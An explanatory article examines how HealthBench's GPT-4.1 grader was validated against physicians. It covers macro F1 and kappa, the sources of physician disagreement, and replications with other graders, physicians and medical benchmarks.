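# HealthBench: does its AI grader agree with physicians as often as physicians agree with each other?

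## How HealthBench grades answers and how its grader was checked

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well AI language models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a user, who may be a member of the public or a health professional. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the conversations span 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

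The physicians also wrote the criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet, and is worth a set number of points. All the criteria for one conversation make up its rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count 48,562 different criteria in the benchmark. Each belongs to one of five "axes": completeness (39% of the criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. These shares come from the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty, and context seeking, which means asking the user for missing details.

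Grading answers by hand is impractical at this scale. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put most of the HealthBench questions to Google and needed 41,180 verdicts to grade the 3,474 AI-written summaries that came back. OpenAI therefore uses a language model, its own GPT-4.1, to grade the answers, so every HealthBench score depends on how reliably GPT-4.1 applies the physicians' criteria. OpenAI tested this and reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other.

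### Grading one answer

Once the model under test has replied, the grading program sends GPT-4.1 a separate request for each rubric criterion, containing the conversation, the reply and that criterion. GPT-4.1 returns a short explanation and a verdict of true (met) or false (not met). A typical reply takes 10 to 20 requests, and no verdict depends on any other.

Pombal and colleagues reprint the full grading prompt in an appendix. The grader's instructions are to judge only the last reply in the conversation, which must satisfy every part of a criterion. However, if a criterion lists examples using "such as", "for example" or "including", the reply need not mention all of them. In the prompt's example, a criterion about the stomach side effects of iron tablets lists nausea, vomiting and constipation, and a reply that mentions only cramps still meets it.

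The program then adds up the points:

score = (points of all criteria the reply meets) ÷ (points of all positive criteria)

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe something a good reply avoids, and they made up about 30% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample. Their points count in the numerator of the score but not the denominator, so a reply loses points for each fault it commits but gains none for avoiding one.

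*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench question from a user who has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. One criterion gives 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain, and another gives 6 for advice to text less and call more. A third subtracts 5 points if the reply does *not* advise seeking professional help should symptoms such as tingling or numbness develop. If these three were the whole rubric, a reply that explained the posture exercises and advised when to seek help, but left out the advice on texting, would score 9/15, or 0.60. The correct verdict on the negative criterion would be "not met", because the reply included the advice to seek help. Without that advice, the verdict would be "met" and the score would drop to (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27.

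Criteria that describe a fault could easily confuse a grader, because "not met" is the favorable verdict. To prevent this, the prompt instructs the grader to decide whether the criterion is true of the reply, not whether the reply is good. It gives two examples, one of them a concise reply judged against the criterion "Is overly verbose".

Accounts differ on whether the grader is given the points for each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) worked from OpenAI's published grading code for *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark. That code puts the points before each criterion's text, so GPT-4.1 can distinguish rewards from penalties. Pombal and colleagues write that the grader has no access to the points. The grading prompt mentions that some criteria have negative point values, which is more consistent with the code than with Pombal and colleagues' account.

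A reply can score below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested a clinical assistant made by their own company, Synduct. In one conversation, a clinician describes a hemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommended fluids, which earned 7 points. It gave no dose for the clotting factor, worth 8 points, and did not tell the clinician to call for help at once, worth 10. A separate criterion deducted 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. On these four criteria, the reply received −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Leaving out the call for help changed the total by 20 points, and the grader could cause an error of the same size by misjudging that part of the reply on both criteria.

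Evaluators handle negative scores differently. Hisada and colleagues, following OpenAI, average the scores of all conversations and then clip the average to between 0 and 1, as does Inspect Evals. The scoring procedure that Ravichandran and colleagues published sets each negative score to zero before averaging, which can raise the final score but not lower it.

### The meta-evaluation

OpenAI calls its check of the grader a meta-evaluation. Each case consists of one conversation, one reply and one criterion. Physicians and GPT-4.1 separately judged the same large set of cases, and OpenAI compared their verdicts.

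OpenAI published the physicians' verdicts, and the fullest description of them comes from outside the company. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the 262 physicians on 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and no case had more than five. The physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly always with one answering "met" and the other "not met".

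The cases draw on only 34 of the pool's 48,562 criteria. These "consensus criteria" recur across many conversations, and several physicians had agreed that they were important. Some share the same wording, so there are only 30 distinct texts. Each consensus criterion has nearly 870 cases on average, far more than a criterion that a physician wrote for a single conversation could have.

OpenAI calculated the grader's agreement figure by comparing its verdict on each case with every individual physician's verdict, as Agnoli and colleagues describe in their own rerun of the procedure. It calculated the physicians' figure by comparing them with one another. When two physicians disagree, the data doesn't mark either as right and OpenAI did not use a vote to decide, so the grader agrees with one and disagrees with the other whatever it answers. Inspect Evals' version of the meta-evaluation instead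 compares the grader with the majority of physicians, so its results are not comparable with OpenAI's. The majority is an awkward standard because most cases have only two physicians, and there is no majority when they disagree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure would be the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other, as "met" is here. OpenAI instead used macro F1, which starts from a separate score for each verdict. For "met", count three kinds of case:

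- TP: grader and physician both say "met"
- FP: the grader says "met", the physician "not met"
- FN: the grader says "not met", the physician "met"

The F1 score for "met" is then

F1(met) = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + FP + FN)

It is 1 if the two never disagree and 0 if they never both say "met". F1(not met) has the same form, with the cases that both call "not met" in place of TP. Macro F1 is the plain average, as in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026):

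macro F1 = ½ · (F1(met) + F1(not met))

Some papers call it balanced F1. It gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one, which is why *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, prefers it to raw agreement. The measure is also symmetric, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes. Swapping the two judges turns every FP into an FN and vice versa, and the formula treats them alike. It can therefore compare two physicians without treating either as the reference.

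Macro F1 does not weight criteria by their points, so a wrong verdict on a 10-point criterion counts no more against the grader than a wrong verdict on a 2-point criterion.

Cohen's kappa is an older measure that corrects for chance directly. In the terms that *NPCBench* (2026) uses for physicians and AI judges, let p_o be the share of cases on which the two agree, and let q_H and q_J be the shares that the human and the judge call "met". Two judges who ignored the cases and gave verdicts at random, each at their usual rate, would still agree on a share

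p_e = q_H·q_J + (1 − q_H)·(1 − q_J)

and kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the real judges cover:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The physicians' 77.0% rate of "met" shows how much the choice of measure matters. We calculated the figures in the table from that rate and the 22.5% rate of split cases. For the last row, we simplified slightly by treating every case as a single pair of physicians, and we divided the splits evenly between the two possible directions.

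| Who is compared | Raw agreement | F1 (met) | F1 (not met) | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grader that always says "met", with a physician | 77.0% | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Random verdicts, 77% of them "met", with a physician | 64.6% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two physicians who split on 22.5% of cases | 77.5% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

A grader that never reads the reply has almost exactly the same raw agreement with physicians as another physician does, but its macro F1 is 0.44, compared with 0.68 for a physician. The table also shows that physicians mostly agree on when a criterion is met, but when one says "not met", the other says the same only about half the time.

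Macro F1 has a misleading zero, however. Random verdicts at the physicians' own rate already earn 0.50, so a score of 0.68 is less impressive than it looks. The link to kappa is exact when both judges say "met" equally often. Write p for that common rate and d for the share of cases on which they differ. Then F1(met) is 1 − d/2p and F1(not met) is 1 − d/2(1 − p), and their average is 1 − d/4p(1 − p). Kappa works out as 1 − d/2p(1 − p). It follows that

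macro F1 = (1 + κ) ÷ 2

The condition always holds in OpenAI's comparison of physicians with each other, because the procedure enters each pair twice, once in each order, which makes the two rates equal. The figures Hisada and colleagues published for pairs of Japanese physicians, a kappa of 0.512 and a balanced F1 of 0.756, fit the formula.

### The result

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the figure between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 is therefore near the top of the physicians' range.

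That comparison sets one overall score against a range of scores for separate themes, so an overall figure for physicians is more useful. The estimate in the table is 0.68, and Agnoli and colleagues measured 0.681 on a random sample of 3,000 cases. The grader's 0.709 is slightly higher. If GPT-4.1 marks criteria as "met" about as often as the physicians do, its score corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42, compared with their 0.36, and neither is high. In the theme where physicians agree least, their macro F1 of 0.57 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.14, little better than chance, so matching them there would be easy and would be little evidence of a grader's quality.

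OpenAI's finding is therefore that, on 34 consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agrees with an individual physician about as often as another physician does. This is a narrower claim than that GPT-4.1 grades as well as a doctor. The comparison is with individual physicians' verdicts, not with answers a panel agreed on after discussing a case. It also leaves out most of what the grader does in practice. Of the 41,180 verdicts that Agnoli and colleagues needed, 6,152 concerned consensus criteria. The other 85% concerned criteria that a physician had written for one particular conversation, which the meta-evaluation does not include.

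## Why physicians disagree, and what matching them proves

GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 looks respectable only because physicians score about 0.68 against one another. The value of that comparison depends partly on why physicians disagree. A grader that matches them has met a low standard if they often misread replies, but no grader could do much better if many cases have no right answer. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas published a statistical re-analysis of the physicians' verdicts that tests several explanations for the disagreement.

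### Where the disagreement comes from

Their main method is variance decomposition. They count each "met" verdict as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then use a statistical model to divide the variation around the average among possible sources. Physicians would account for a large share of the variation if strict ones answered "not met" far more often than lenient ones, regardless of the case, and so would the criteria if some were much harder to meet than others.

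Physician identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation, so differences in strictness between physicians matter little. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% is unexplained. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

They treat the unexplained 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgment, but some of it is not disagreement at all. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies. Some replies meet a criterion and others do not, and physicians often agree on which is which. The rate of split cases allows a rough separation. If two physicians differ on a share d of cases and say "met" at a rate p, then

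share of variation within cases = (d/2) ÷ p(1 − p) = 0.1125 ÷ 0.177 ≈ 64%

About 61 of the 81.8 points are disagreement that remains after subtracting the 2.4% for physician identity. The other 21 are differences between cases that physicians agree about.

Borgohain and Mariathas also modeled which cases split the physicians. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, depending on the method. Features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion predicted splits with an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model's numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties they compared differed significantly. Physicians split more on middling replies than on clearly good or bad ones, but partly because the measure of a reply's quality came from the same verdicts.

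### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The clearest result is about uncertainty. For 711 conversations, physicians had separately agreed on whether the user's question involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often the graders disagreed in each of these categories.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
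| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagree are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when information is missing and 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. For real medical ambiguity, the odds ratio is 1.01, meaning no detectable effect. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unsettled, but when a user leaves out their age or medication, each physician may fill the gap differently.

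The type of uncertainty explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if conversations were better specified. Still, if physicians disagreed on conversations with missing information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, disagreement in this subset could fall from 19% to 13%, a drop of almost a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the difference. The comparison did not hold the criterion constant, so physicians may have been applying harder criteria to those conversations.

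Most cases have judgments from only two physicians, so a split does not show whether one physician's view was unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data also can't distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from a lapse of attention. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

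### Disagreement in other medical judgments

Physicians disagree at similar rates on other tasks. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used 6,900 readings of breast biopsies by 115 pathologists, who sorted each slide into one of four categories from benign to invasive cancer. Two pathologists reading the same slide agreed 70.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, pathologists scored lung tumors for PD-L1, a protein doctors measure to help them choose a treatment. Two pathologists scoring the same tumor agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

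HealthBench's physicians have slightly higher raw agreement but a much lower kappa, roughly 0.36, because most of their verdicts are "met". Their kappa is closer to the 0.28 that Borgohain and Mariathas quote for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression in field trials.

Such rates also depend on which cases the researchers choose. Elmore and colleagues' test set contained unusually many difficult slides, and single readings differed from the expert reference diagnosis 24.7% of the time. For breast biopsies in general, The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* gives an estimate of about 8%. A different selection of conversations and criteria in HealthBench's meta-evaluation could likewise raise or lower its 22.5%.

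### Does disagreement cap the grader's score?

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement mechanically caps the score a grader can achieve, and that 0.709 therefore reflects this disagreement more than a weakness of GPT-4.1. The idea appeared earlier in machine learning. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between human annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

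A cap does exist, but it is well above 0.709. Suppose every case has two physicians, and imagine the best possible grader. It matches both physicians whenever they agree and one of them whenever they split, so its raw agreement with individual physicians is

77.5% + ½ · 22.5% ≈ 89%

A grader that matched physicians whenever they agreed with each other would have a macro F1 of 0.84 if it answered "met" on half of the cases where they disagreed, and 0.86 if it answered "not met" on all of those cases. Disagreement among physicians therefore explains only about half of the gap between GPT-4.1's 0.709 and a perfect 1.

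The other half comes from cases where the physicians agree with each other and GPT-4.1 disagrees with both. If GPT-4.1 marks criteria as met as often as physicians do, its macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to about 79% raw agreement. That is 10 points below the cap, so GPT-4.1 must disagree with both physicians on roughly 12% of the cases where they agree. A third physician would also disagree with some of those pairs, so this does not show that GPT-4.1 is worse than a physician, but a better grader could agree with physicians more often.

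Exceeding the rate at which physicians agree with each other also doesn't prove better judgment. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that detect abnormal recordings of brain activity. On one dataset, they exceeded the supposed ceiling set by agreement between experts. A single team had labeled that dataset, and the paper explains that a model can learn to replicate one team's judgment.

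Borgohain and Mariathas also write that GPT-4.1 "navigates the same irreducible ambiguity that physicians cannot resolve". This is hard to reconcile with their finding that physicians split no more often on conversations with real medical ambiguity than on those with no uncertainty. By "ambiguity" they may have meant all the variation they could not explain. But disagreement may be reducible even when its cause is unknown, and physicians might settle many of the splits by rereading the reply.

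### Why equal agreement does not mean equal worth

Other benchmarks rely on the same comparison as OpenAI. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between an AI grader and human annotators, and 0.76 among the annotators, and describes the grader as approximately as consistent with people as people are with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also treats comparable agreement as support for using its AI graders on the whole benchmark. This is justified only if the graders' errors do no more damage than human errors, which an agreement rate cannot establish.

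A simple illustration, with invented error rates, shows the problem. Suppose every case has a true verdict and each physician gets it wrong 13% of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

This is close to the real rate. A grader that also errs on 13% of cases, with errors unrelated to the physicians', would agree with each physician 77% of the time too, so the meta-evaluation would rate it as equal to a physician.

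The difference appears when several verdicts are combined. A majority of three physicians is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same case:

3 · 0.13² · 0.87 + 0.13³ ≈ 0.046

If the grader's errors are independent across runs, taking the majority of three runs lowers the error rate from 13% to below 5%. But if the grader misreads the same kinds of reply in the same way every time, all three runs make the same errors, and the majority is still wrong in 13% of cases. Grading more conversations doesn't remove these systematic errors either. If they favor one model's style of reply, they raise that model's score on every conversation where the style appears.

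Real physicians' errors are not fully independent. Elmore and colleagues simulated a majority of three pathologists by combining separate readings, taking the middle diagnosis if all three differed. The error rate fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. With independent errors and only two possible diagnoses, it would have fallen to about 15%. Many pathologists misread the same slides. A single reading of a slide with atypia was wrong 52.2% of the time, and the error rate for these slides stayed above 34% under every second-opinion strategy they tried. If a majority of three reduced the errors of HealthBench's physicians in the same proportion, the error rate in the illustration would fall from 13% to about 9.5%, not 5%. Physicians would then have a smaller advantage over a grader with systematic errors.

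The obvious remedy is to combine different AI models, but they share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

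n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, but did this by drawing verdicts at random from the pooled human answers, not by following ten actual people. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three models were together equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Neither experiment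 used health conversations, so the exact figures may not apply to HealthBench. Both experiments show that agreement among graders from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent graders.

### Cases without a single true verdict

The illustration assumes that every case has a true verdict, and many may not. Two competent physicians can read the same reply and disagree about whether its warning is clear enough. The minority view in such cases is not an error, and the spread of physicians' verdicts may be a better target than a single verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full spread, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Kohli also concedes that on contested items the majority of 100 people may express a preference rather than a correct answer.

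OpenAI's comparison does not reward a grader for reproducing the spread of physicians' opinions. Suppose 70% of physicians would say a reply meets a criterion. Two physicians chosen at random agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A grader that always answers "met" agrees with a random physician 70% of the time, more often than physicians agree with each other, but its answers don't show that 30% of physicians would disagree.

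Measuring the spread would take many more verdicts per case, because two are not enough to tell a contested case from a settled one. In the same example, two physicians would both say "met" 49% of the time and both say "not met" 9% of the time, so they would agree on this contested case 58% of the time.

Discussion can settle some disagreements between physicians, but not all. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists from the UK and Ireland judged whether ten slides, chosen for their difficulty, showed atypia. They were unanimous on two. After two meetings to discuss the slides, between 9 and 11 of them voted again on each slide, and they were unanimous on four and split on six. On one slide, 10 of the 13 had seen atypia before the meetings, but only 3 of 9 did afterward, so even a large majority of independent judgments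 can differ from the experts' view after discussion.

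## Repeat tests with other graders, physicians and criteria

OpenAI's result comes from comparing one grader, GPT-4.1, with one group of physicians on 34 criteria. Other researchers have since varied the grader, the physicians and the criteria, often more than one at a time.

### Other graders on the same verdicts

Pombal and colleagues changed only the grader. They ran five other models on the cases in OpenAI's meta-evaluation and compared each model with individual physicians, as OpenAI had done.

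| Grader | Macro F1 against physicians |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 0.61 |

All five score below GPT-4.1's 0.709. Pombal and colleagues consider scores above 0.6 solid, but physicians reach about 0.68 with each other, and only Qwen matches that. So not every capable model matches physicians. GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-4.1 but agrees with physicians less.

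*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was also the best of the graders OpenAI compared. It gives GPT-4.1's score as 0.79, which conflicts with the 0.709 that Borgohain and Mariathas report. Picking the best of several graders hardly inflates a score based on tens of thousands of verdicts, but it means the result applies to GPT-4.1 and not to other models that evaluators use instead.

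### New physicians in Japan

Hisada and colleagues changed the physicians, the criteria and the language. To check their graders, they had two physicians per conversation judge one reply against the whole rubric, so most of the criteria were specific to that conversation. A group of the study's authors, centered on its physicians, then settled the disagreements, leaving 997 labels from 77 conversations.

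They tested nine grader configurations against these labels. The best was Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, with a macro F1 of 0.851. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.850, and GPT-6.1-Sol was last with 0.795. Qwen's score fell to between 0.820 and 0.825 when it reasoned before answering. All nine configurations scored higher than the physicians' macro F1 with each other, which was 0.756. Hisada and colleagues cite MedHELM, a broad suite of medical tests for language models, as an earlier example of the same pattern.

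However, the graders were compared with labels from which the adjudicators had removed much of the individual variation, while the physicians were compared with each other. Against the adjudicated labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader.

That comparison favors the physicians, because the labels came from their own verdicts. About half the labels are "met", so macro F1 nearly equals raw agreement. One physician therefore differed from the labels on about 14% of cases and the other on about 10%. These add up to 24%, almost exactly the share of cases on which the two disagreed. The adjudicators evidently kept nearly every verdict the physicians shared and adopted one physician's verdict when the two disagreed.

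Hisada and colleagues do not report how often the graders agree with individual physicians, but their numbers allow an estimate. A grader matches one of the two physicians on every split case, so its average agreement with an individual is

(share of all cases where the physicians agree and the grader matches them) + ½ · 0.24

Suppose the best grader matches the labels 85% of the time on both split and unsplit cases. Its agreement with an individual physician is then 0.76 · 0.85 + 0.12, or about 0.77. If it does no better than chance on split cases, it must match more often on unsplit ones to reach 85% overall, and its agreement with a physician rises to 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.72 to 0.80 for GPT-6.1-Sol. The best graders therefore probably agree with a physician at least as often as another physician does (0.76), but GPT-6.1-Sol may not.

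The physicians had also reviewed the wording of the criteria in the session where they graded the replies. Hisada and colleagues list this as a limitation because an independent panel reading the finished criteria might have agreed less.

#### A check against OpenAI's physicians

Fifty-two of the Japanese study's conversations also appear in OpenAI's meta-evaluation, where they account for 412 cases and 852 physician verdicts. Hisada and colleagues ran unnamed English-language graders on these cases. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 with each other. With only 412 cases, chance could explain part of the gap, but four of Pombal and colleagues' five graders also fell short of physicians.

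Much of the drop from about 0.85 to 0.67 may come from the measure, because the same amount of disagreement lowers macro F1 more when one verdict is rare. The Japanese physicians disagreed on 24.4% of cases and OpenAI's on 22.5%, yet the Japanese physicians had the higher macro F1, 0.756 against 0.68. "Met" made up 48% of the Japanese labels and 77% of the verdicts in OpenAI's data. If "met" also makes up 77% of the verdicts in the 412 cases, a macro F1 of 0.67 means about 77% raw agreement, which is the low end of the estimate for the best grader in Japan.

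Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare directly. The gap between graders and physicians within one benchmark is more informative.

#### Similar agreement, different scores

Graders with similar macro F1 can still give models very different scores, because macro F1 does not measure whether a grader's errors cancel out or push scores in one direction. All nine configurations were stricter than the adjudicated labels. Qwen3.8-27B scored replies 0.046 too low on average and GPT-6.1-Sol 0.219 too low, although their macro F1 differs by only 0.056. A model that scores 0.60 under the physicians' labels would receive about 0.55 from the first grader and 0.38 from the second.

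A uniform shift in scores would not change the ranking of models, but it would matter to anyone who compares scores from different graders or reads a score as the share of physicians' requirements that a model meets.

### Verdicts that change on re-grading

A grader can also give different verdicts when it grades the same reply twice. In the Japanese study, 183 criteria had the same text, points and conversations in two versions of the benchmark, so Qwen3.8-27B graded the same replies against the same criteria twice. 7.3% of its verdicts changed. The rubrics have about 13 criteria each, so that is roughly one changed verdict per reply on average.

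Most of these changes cancel out over many conversations. Three complete gradings of the 997 cases gave macro F1 scores of 0.852, 0.848 and 0.845. But one changed verdict on a heavily weighted criterion could still greatly change the score of a single reply.

The 7.3% also helps separate random errors from repeatable ones. Suppose every verdict has the same small chance e of departing from the grader's usual answer. Two runs then differ when exactly one of them departs:

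2e(1 − e) = 0.073, which gives e ≈ 0.038

Taking the majority of many runs would therefore correct at most about 4 percentage points of error. Qwen3.8-27B disagrees with the adjudicated labels on about 15% of cases, so most of its disagreements would recur if it graded the same cases again. GPT-4.1's grades may change at random more or less often.

### Other medical benchmarks

Three other benchmarks adopted HealthBench's style of grading and checked their graders against physicians. The table gives the result for each one's main grader.

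| Benchmark | Physicians | Grader | Grader's macro F1 | Physicians' macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveMedBench* | 2 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76, against each physician | 0.89, with each other |
| *ClinConsensus* | 135, in two groups | GPT-5.1 | 0.759, against each group | 0.772, between the groups |
| Med Evidence Bench | 3, plus 1 to settle splits | gpt-oss-120b | 0.930, against the majority of three | 0.904, against the other physicians |

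The least favorable result comes from *LiveMedBench*, the only one of the three to use GPT-4.1. Two physicians judged replies to 50 real medical questions against 292 criteria, which a small language model had derived from other physicians' answers. GPT-4.1's score is the average of its agreement with each physician, as in OpenAI's comparison. GPT-4.1 fails OpenAI's standard because it agrees with a physician much less than another physician does, although *LiveMedBench* concludes that the grader is an effective proxy for human judgment. The agreement score falls short of 1 by 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and by 0.11 for the physicians. If all the judges said "met" at similar rates, these shortfalls are proportional to the rates of disagreement, so GPT-4.1 disagreed with a physician about 2.2 times as often as the physicians disagreed with each other.

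The criteria may explain part of this. *LiveMedBench* breaks a physician's advice into single facts to check for, such as norovirus being the likely cause. Two physicians can easily agree on whether a reply contains such a fact, so their level of agreement is harder for a grader to match. The 0.89 also comes from only two physicians, who may be unusually like-minded.

*ClinConsensus* has far more data, with two separate groups of physicians each giving 82,500 verdicts on answers from 11 models to 250 Chinese cases. One group was mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other was mostly senior physicians. GPT-5.1's agreement score was 0.779 with the first group and 0.738 with the second, and the average of the two was only slightly below the agreement between the groups. GPT-5.1 was much stricter than either group, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0%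 and 54.3%.

Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, averaged 0.777, better than GPT-5.1. After training on physicians' verdicts about 12 other models' answers, it reached 0.826, well above the 0.772 between the two groups. Such training can teach a grader particular physicians' habits along with their medical judgment, but the gain shows that general-purpose models could be better graders. The choice of grader also affected the rankings. GPT-5.1 and the trained model agreed on two of the top three models and four of the top five.

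Agreement between the physicians varied with the model whose answers they judged, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. The *ClinConsensus* paper attributes many low-agreement cases to answers that are plausible overall but leave a key detail implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. OpenAI's physicians judged replies from models available by early 2025, so agreement on today's models could be higher or lower for both physicians and graders.

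*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports the most favorable result, from Med Evidence Bench. Three senior physicians judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro's interpretations of laboratory reports on 1,296 criteria, and the grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930 against their majority. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. This is close to using a majority of three, because a third vote cannot change the outcome once two physicians agree. The grader and the physicians were therefore tested against similar standards, unlike in the Japanese study.

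The grader had the higher score for five of the six kinds of criterion. The exception was critical errors, such as altering a patient's test results, where it scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. The grader's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so the difference may be due to chance. It still deserves attention because missing a critical error is worse than most other mistakes.

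Agreement also varied with the kind of judgment. The grader scored 0.968 when judging whether a calculation was right but 0.848 when judging whether the model had correctly applied medical evidence to the patient. The physicians also scored lowest when judging the use of evidence, at 0.801.

### Grading without physicians' criteria

These benchmarks give the grader a specific statement to check. DeLucia and colleagues tested graders that had to decide what an answer should contain. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, rated whether medical answers were complete. In one dataset, MedExpert, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The models' ratings separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, little or no better than guessing. Giving the models an AI-written checklist left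 the AUC at 0.50 to 0.51.

DeLucia and colleagues also used 1,281 HealthBench conversations, but their "clinician" labels are indirect. GPT-4.1 checked the benchmark's ideal answers against the physicians' positive criteria, and an answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. The three models had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.66 without the criteria and 0.85 to 0.93 with them. DeLucia and colleagues set the higher figures aside as circular, because they mostly show that other models apply the criteria as GPT-4.1 does.

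The MedExpert result suggests that much of the medical judgment in a HealthBench score comes from the physicians who wrote the criteria. A grader can be useful for checking responses against those criteria even if it could not have decided which criteria mattered.

A model and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's reason was that the answer did not mention conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Such mismatches are less likely in HealthBench because each verdict concerns one criterion. But when a criterion has several parts, a grader and a physician may still both answer "not met" because of different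 parts.

### From 34 criteria to 48,562

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 on fewer than 0.1% of HealthBench's criteria. That would not be a serious problem if the 34 were a random sample. Suppose the grader's agreement with physicians varied from one criterion to another with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 34 random criteria would then have a standard error of

0.10 ÷ √34 ≈ 0.017

which is small enough to be useful. But the consensus criteria are not a random sample. They recur across many conversations, so their wording has to be general. A criterion for one conversation can name a drug, a dose or a test result. Extra verdicts on the same 34 criteria make the estimate for those criteria more precise, but they give no information about how the grader handles the others.

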